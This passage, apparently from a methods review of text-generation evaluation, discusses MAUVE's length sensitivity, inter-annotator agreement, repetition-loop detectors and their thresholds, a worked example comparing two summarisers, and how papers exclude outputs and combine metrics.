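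With only eight systems, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation as far from zero as −0.21, so this result does not show that MAUVE scored the worse systems higher. Kendall's tau for the same comparison was 0.00, which means MAUVE ranked as many pairs of systems in the right order as in the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues used only what the annotators had read, 256 tokens per text and about 600 texts per system. MAUVE's developers had used longer texts and larger samples. On the short texts, MAUVE gave the eight systems similar scores, so small changes could change their ranking.

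Text length can also greatly change MAUVE's scores. When Liu and colleagues cut texts at 384 tokens, GPT-2 Large scored 0.58 and ELF-L 0.73, where 1 is the best score. At 512 tokens, GPT-2 Large scored 0.83 and ELF-L 0.06. Human text stayed between 0.94 and 0.95. This may be because the GPT-2 version of MAUVE takes its vector from the last token, so moving the cut changes which words have the most influence.

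A correlation reported for MAUVE applies only to the vectors, text length and sample size used to measure it. A researcher who changes any of these needs a new comparison with human judgements. CHORD's correlation of 0.98 also comes from a single protocol, which its developers chose.

### How far people agree with one another

Human ratings are an imperfect standard, since two equally careful groups of judges would give the same texts somewhat different average ratings. Under the usual statistical assumptions, if the two groups' ratings have a correlation of r, an evaluator that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of only √r with either group. For r = 0.60, the limit is 0.77. An evaluator's correlation of 0.6 with human ratings can therefore be better than it looks when the judges disagree.

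In the blind comparison from the CHORD study, the two annotators gave the same answer for 49 of 60 pairs, or 82 percent. Each annotator chose the human text for 45 pairs, though not always the same ones, so they would have agreed on about 60 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.817 − 0.597) ÷ (1 − 0.597) = 0.55

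This is moderate agreement, and with only 60 pairs the 95 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 0.76.

The annotators disagreed on 4 of the 10 pairs with text from GPT-2 Large. They agreed on every pair with text from MDLM, always preferring the human text. The sample is small, but the result fits the expectation that people disagree most when two texts are close in quality. Disagreement between judges can therefore explain why an evaluator ranks two decent summaries unreliably. It is a poor explanation for a high overall score on a text that repeats one sentence ten times, because few readers would call such a text good.

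Readers may still disagree about which rating to lower for repetition. In the GLIMMER study, some annotators counted repetition against fluency, while others strictly followed the definition, which judges fluency sentence by sentence. A high fluency score for text that repeats in a loop would agree with only the second group.

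## When the scores can carry a claim and when they are only supplementary

Human judges are expensive and often agree only moderately, so developers have good reasons to rely on automatic scores. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) favor small evaluators, arguing that LLM judges are often costly and give ratings that change with the wording of the prompt. The OmniScore evaluators they developed have fewer than a billion parameters and always give the same text the same score. A developer can run one on every output of every version, and another researcher can reproduce the scores exactly.

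An evaluator can also make the same mistake every time, as UniEval's fluency score does with duplicated sentences. OmniScore was trained on about 564,000 texts labeled by GPT-4.1, so it may share GPT-4.1's weaknesses. The human ratings in OmniScore's test set average 4.33 out of 5, so few of its texts can be useless.

### What a score needs before it can carry a claim

Suppose a developer claims that system A writes more coherent news summaries than system B. Automatic scores can be the main evidence if someone has compared the evaluator with human ratings on text from the same task and of roughly the same length. Gehrmann and colleagues doubt that scores based on similarity to a reference can be trusted outside a few established uses, such as ranking translation systems.

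The evaluator must also give lower scores to texts that contain the failures these systems might produce. The developer can check this within minutes by running a perturbation test on a hundred of their own texts.

A score is much weaker evidence of quality once a developer has used it to select outputs or train the model that generates them. Suppose eight texts are equally good and the evaluator's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.07 above the true value on average. A developer who selects outputs with one evaluator should therefore report scores from another, preferably one with different weaknesses.

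Finally, the difference between the systems' scores must be larger than the noise. If both systems summarize the same n articles, the developer can subtract one score from the other for each article. The mean of these differences has a standard error of s ÷ √n, where s is their standard deviation. With s = 0.12 and 100 articles, the standard error is 0.012, so a lead of 0.02 could be chance. Using 10,000 articles would reduce the standard error to 0.0012, but it would not correct an evaluator that consistently rewards loops.

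When one of the systems may loop and nobody has checked for looping, the scores are only supplementary evidence. Small reasoning models are an obvious case. In *Wait, Wait, Wait...*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues found that at low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76 percent of its responses to competition mathematics problems, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 percent.

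Compressed or sped-up models also need a check for repetition. *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data* (2026) tests ways to make a model faster by reading only part of its weights. With one rule for choosing which weights to read, Gemma 4 repeated phrases until it reached the 32,768-token limit, and it scored 11.7 on reasoning questions. With another rule that read about as much of the model, it scored 56.3. The paper also cites work in which pruning increased loops while perplexity stayed stable, so a developer who compared only perplexity before and after pruning would have missed the problem.

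The scores are also supplementary if the texts are much longer than those in the validation set or come from a new domain, or if the scoring model shares a base model with one of the systems. The scores can still help a developer decide which outputs to read first.

### Cheap checks for repetition

Several simple checks can find repetition without a quality score. In the table, an n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens.

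| Check | Formula | Common false alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 1 − distinct sentences ÷ all sentences | refrains, short replies such as "Yes.", standard legal clauses | copies with one changed word, loops without full stops |
| Distinct n-grams | distinct n-grams ÷ all n-grams | long texts, code, lists with a fixed layout | a short loop in a long text |
| Compression ratio | original size ÷ compressed size | code, tables, long texts | most reworded repetition |
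| Embedding similarity | highest cosine between a sentence and any earlier one | parallel list entries, contract clauses that differ in one term | loops inside one sentence |

To count duplicate sentences, a program splits the text into sentences and compares them, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Five copies of one sentence give a value of 0.8, because four of the five are repeats. Xu and colleagues found that sentences rarely repeat back to back in Wikipedia articles, so even one consecutive duplicate in ordinary prose is worth checking. Ignoring sentences of fewer than five words removes many false alarms. Counting only consecutive copies also excludes most refrains, which usually return after a verse.

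The distinct n-gram score for four-word sequences is 1 minus rep-4. When computed on single words, the score can also detect repetition that has been reworded. In the earlier example about a closed bridge, rep-4 is 0, but only 9 of the 20 words are distinct, a ratio of 0.45. Ivgi and colleagues used the single-token version to track degenerate text that does not repeat word for word. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, while the biographies written by weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

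A compression program such as gzip replaces repeated strings with short pointers, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the compression ratio because it is fast and agrees closely with most n-gram measures. The paper joins all of a system's outputs before compressing them, so the ratio reflects both loops within a text and stock phrases that recur across texts. A developer can find individual looping outputs by compressing each one separately.

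Embedding similarity is meant for repetition that the other checks miss. A model turns each sentence into a vector, and the program computes the cosine between the vectors a and b of two sentences:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A value near 1 suggests that two sentences mean nearly the same thing. However, "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" may also get a high value, as may a sentence and its negation.

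The evidence that embeddings can detect repetition is weak so far. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* used BERTScore to compare different outputs from the same source. The averages for three kinds of human text and six models all lay between 0.667 and 0.702, and the measure did not separate human from machine text. That test compared separate texts, so looping sentences within one text might stand out more clearly. A developer could set a similarity threshold that only 1 percent of comparable human texts exceed, then read the texts it flags.

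Users sometimes want repetition. Chen and Wang wrote 12 prompts that ask for it, including songs with a chorus after each verse and SQL statements that share a fixed line. Two small models with their usual settings repeated the text as often as requested in 91 and 95 percent of outputs. With DRY, a method that makes tokens less likely if they would extend a verbatim repeat, those rates fell to 12 and 10 percent. A filter that rejected every repetitive output would also discard correct answers, so the filter needs access to the user's request.

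### Where to set the threshold

Researchers choose very different thresholds. *CAST* (2026), which describes a television captioning system, requires many repetitions so that it will not flag a speaker who says "no no no". The check flagged 55 of the 9,001 segments that reached it, or 0.61 percent.

| Work | What counts as a loop |
|---|---|
| *CAST* | a phrase at least 6 times in a row, or one character at least 5 times |
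| Chen and Wang | at least 4 tokens, at least 5 times in a row, covering at least 60 tokens |
| Pipis and colleagues | any 30-gram that occurs at least 20 times |
| *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* | rep-4 of at least 0.30 in two consecutive 32-word windows |

Ten copies of a 20-token sentence are a loop by Chen and Wang's definition, but the definition used by Pipis and colleagues would require 21. Pipis and colleagues study reasoning that can run to many thousands of tokens and may legitimately return to the same formula. The speech study uses short windows so that a long normal passage doesn't dilute the loop. Its cutoff is 0.30 because, in its examples, a phrase occurred at most twice in windows scoring below 0.30 and three times in windows scoring 0.30.

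The threshold strongly affects the reported rate. Chen and Wang found 233 loops in 1,780 outputs with their main definition, 309 with a looser one (three repetitions and 30 tokens), and 169 with a stricter one (ten repetitions and 150 tokens). The rate ranges from 9 to 17 percent for the same texts. But their main conclusion, about which loops DRY fails to stop, held under every definition.

*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) shows a sensible way to choose repetition thresholds. Before the full experiment, the researchers inspected 100 transcripts and found that normal ones repeated a five-word sequence at most five times. That maximum occurred in voice commands with intentional repetition. They set their thresholds on that basis, then recomputed the results with a looser and a stricter setting. The overall loop rate changed, but the contrast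 between the compressed and uncompressed models remained.

### Longer texts look more repetitive

The share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer, even if the writing is equally varied, because every added word increases the total but only a new word increases the number of distinct words. The compression ratio also makes longer texts look less varied. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62, while summaries averaging 52 words had a ratio of 2.28, although journalists wrote both.

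Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, propose a correction. They divide the number of distinct words N by the number to expect if a program drew C words at random from a vocabulary of V equally common words:

adjusted score = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1) ÷ V)^C])

Dividing the number of distinct words by the number expected for a text of that length, instead of by the length itself, raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings of diversity for ten methods of generating dialogue. The correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. This correction helps much less with single texts. With a vocabulary of 30,522 words, the formula predicts 298.5 distinct words in a 300-word text, so dividing by that number is almost the same as dividing by 300. Real texts repeat common words such as "the" much sooner than the formula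 assumes.

For single texts, a developer can instead compare each text only with others of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) does this with 800,000 stories from two models. It groups them by word count, divides each group into ten bands by diversity score, and reports which band a new story falls into. Human-written texts would be a safer basis for detecting loops, because a model's stories may contain loops themselves.

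### A worked example with two systems

In an invented example, systems A and B each summarize the same 1,000 news articles, and an evaluator scores the summaries for coherence from 0 to 1. A averages 0.800 and B averages 0.810. The differences between the paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the standard error of the mean difference is 0.0044. B's lead is more than twice the standard error and would pass a common significance test.

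The developer first tests the evaluator on 100 of A's summaries. She makes a second version of each, in which one sentence occurs ten times in a row, and scores both versions. The repetition raises the mean score from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowers the score of only 15 summaries. Because the evaluator scores looping text higher on average, B's lead isn't credible unless something other than repetition explains it.

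Next she looks for loops with a program that flags every summary in which a phrase of at least four words occurs three times in a row. It flags 6 from A and 57 from B. She reads all 63 and finds 50 real loops, all from B. The other 13 are false alarms, such as quoted chants. B therefore loops in 5 percent of its outputs, with a 95 percent interval from 3.8 to 6.5 percent.

The 50 looping summaries average 0.96, and B's other 950 average 0.802, so B's mean is 0.95 × 0.802 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.810. The loops raise it by only 0.008, which nobody would notice in a table of results. A better evaluator would not make them much more visible in the mean. If it scored each loop at 0.70, well below B's other summaries, the loops would lower B's mean by only 0.005.

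The comparison depends on how the developer treats these 50 summaries:

| Treatment of the looping summaries | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the evaluator's scores | 0.800 | 0.810 |
| Leave them out of B's mean | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Leave out the same 50 articles for both systems | 0.804 | 0.802 |
| Score them as 0 | 0.800 | 0.762 |

The third row differs from the second because B looped on difficult articles, where A's average was only 0.724. Leaving those articles out for B alone gives B an easier test. Real models can also loop more on difficult inputs. Pipis and colleagues found that one small reasoning model looped on 51 percent of its attempts at hard problems and 13 percent at easy ones. The last row depends on the choice of 0, but if a looping summary is useless to users, it comes closest to their experience.

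Finally, people read 60 random summaries from each system without knowing which system wrote them. They should find about three loops in B's summaries, but a sample this small would often miss rarer loops, so the reading can't replace the count. But it can reveal reworded loops and other faults that the program doesn't look for.

The readers also examine B's 50 highest-scoring summaries. In this example, 20 of them loop, whereas a random 50 would contain two or three that do. Reading the highest-scoring outputs is the quickest way to find faults that an evaluator rewards, and it would have revealed the looping even if the developer had never thought of repetition.

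She can now report that the two systems score about the same on articles where neither loops, and that B loops in 5 percent of cases. These results do not support her original claim that B is more coherent.

### Leaving out failed outputs

The GLIMMER paper leaves PRIMERA out of its UniEval results and explains why. There is a good argument for this, because readers who skim a table will take a misleading score at face value. But a paper can omit the score without hiding the system's failure, by reporting how many outputs looped and what people thought of them. Without the count, readers can't tell whether the problem affected a few summaries or hundreds.

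Exclusion rules can remove loops even when they aren't written to target repetition. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests whether models mix a user's comments into the text they are editing. It excludes empty outputs, errors and outputs that hit the length limit. This is reasonable for its question, and the paper reports that between 255 and 300 of 300 examples remain in the most affected condition. A study of writing quality with the same rule would discard most loops, since they usually continue to the limit.

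Reporting how many examples were excluded lets readers work out how much the exclusions could change the result. Suppose a model fails on half of 255 usable examples, and another 45 were excluded. Its failure rate on all 300 could be anywhere from 42.5 percent, if it would have succeeded on every excluded example, to 57.5 percent, if it would have failed on every one. The ranking of two models whose rates differ by five points could then easily reverse.

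Chen and Wang asked models for lists and other structured outputs and measured the share of the requested items that each output contained. They counted an output that reached the length limit before giving an answer as zero items. Qwen3-4B answered in 62.2 percent of cases and produced 34.0 percent of the items on average. Leaving out the unanswered cases would have raised the average to about 55 percent.

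### How papers choose and combine metrics

Few papers explain their choice of evaluator. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. About 94 percent of those that evaluated a system used automatic metrics, and 51 percent used both automatic and human evaluation. The papers used metrics 634 times, under 283 names. For 77 percent of these uses, they gave no reason for choosing the metric, and for another 10 percent the reason was that earlier work had used it. They cited agreement with human judgements for only five uses.

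BLEU and ROUGE were still the most common, with 95 and 92 uses. Perplexity had 32 and BARTScore 12. UniEval had 8, as many as all measures of n-gram repetition combined. Schmidtová and colleagues advise researchers to explain how their metrics compensate for one another's blind spots. Adding metrics doesn't help if they share a blind spot. For example, UniEval's fluency score and perplexity can both improve when a text loops.

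Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, found that most text generation papers list several metrics separately. The share of papers that combined them in a true multicriteria comparison fell from 10.2 percent in 2022 to 7.6 percent in 2024, and the share that used statistical tests or confidence intervals fell from 32.6 to 28.0 percent.

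The simplest way to combine criteria is a weighted average, but the weights are hard to justify, and a high score on one criterion can make up for a complete failure on another. Garces Arias and colleagues avoid weights by saying that one system dominates another if its average quality is at least as high under every scoring rule consistent with the criteria. Their method uses only the order of human ratings, but for automatic scores it also uses the size of the differences. The systems that no other system strictly dominates form a "front", and a statistical test shows whether a system's place in it could be due to chance.

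They used the method to compare human-written text with text generated by a Qwen model in five ways. The criteria were two human ratings and an automatic score that combines perplexity, diversity and coherence. As they had expected, human writing remained competitive with all five.

This method is still vulnerable to an evaluator that rewards loops. Because a scoring rule may put all its weight on one criterion, a system cannot dominate another that has a higher average on any criterion. In the worked example, B would dominate A if the coherence score were the only criterion. If the developer adds a second criterion that scores texts 1 without a loop and 0 with one, neither system dominates and both are in the front. A can dominate B only if the developer removes the faulty coherence score or corrects it for the looping texts.
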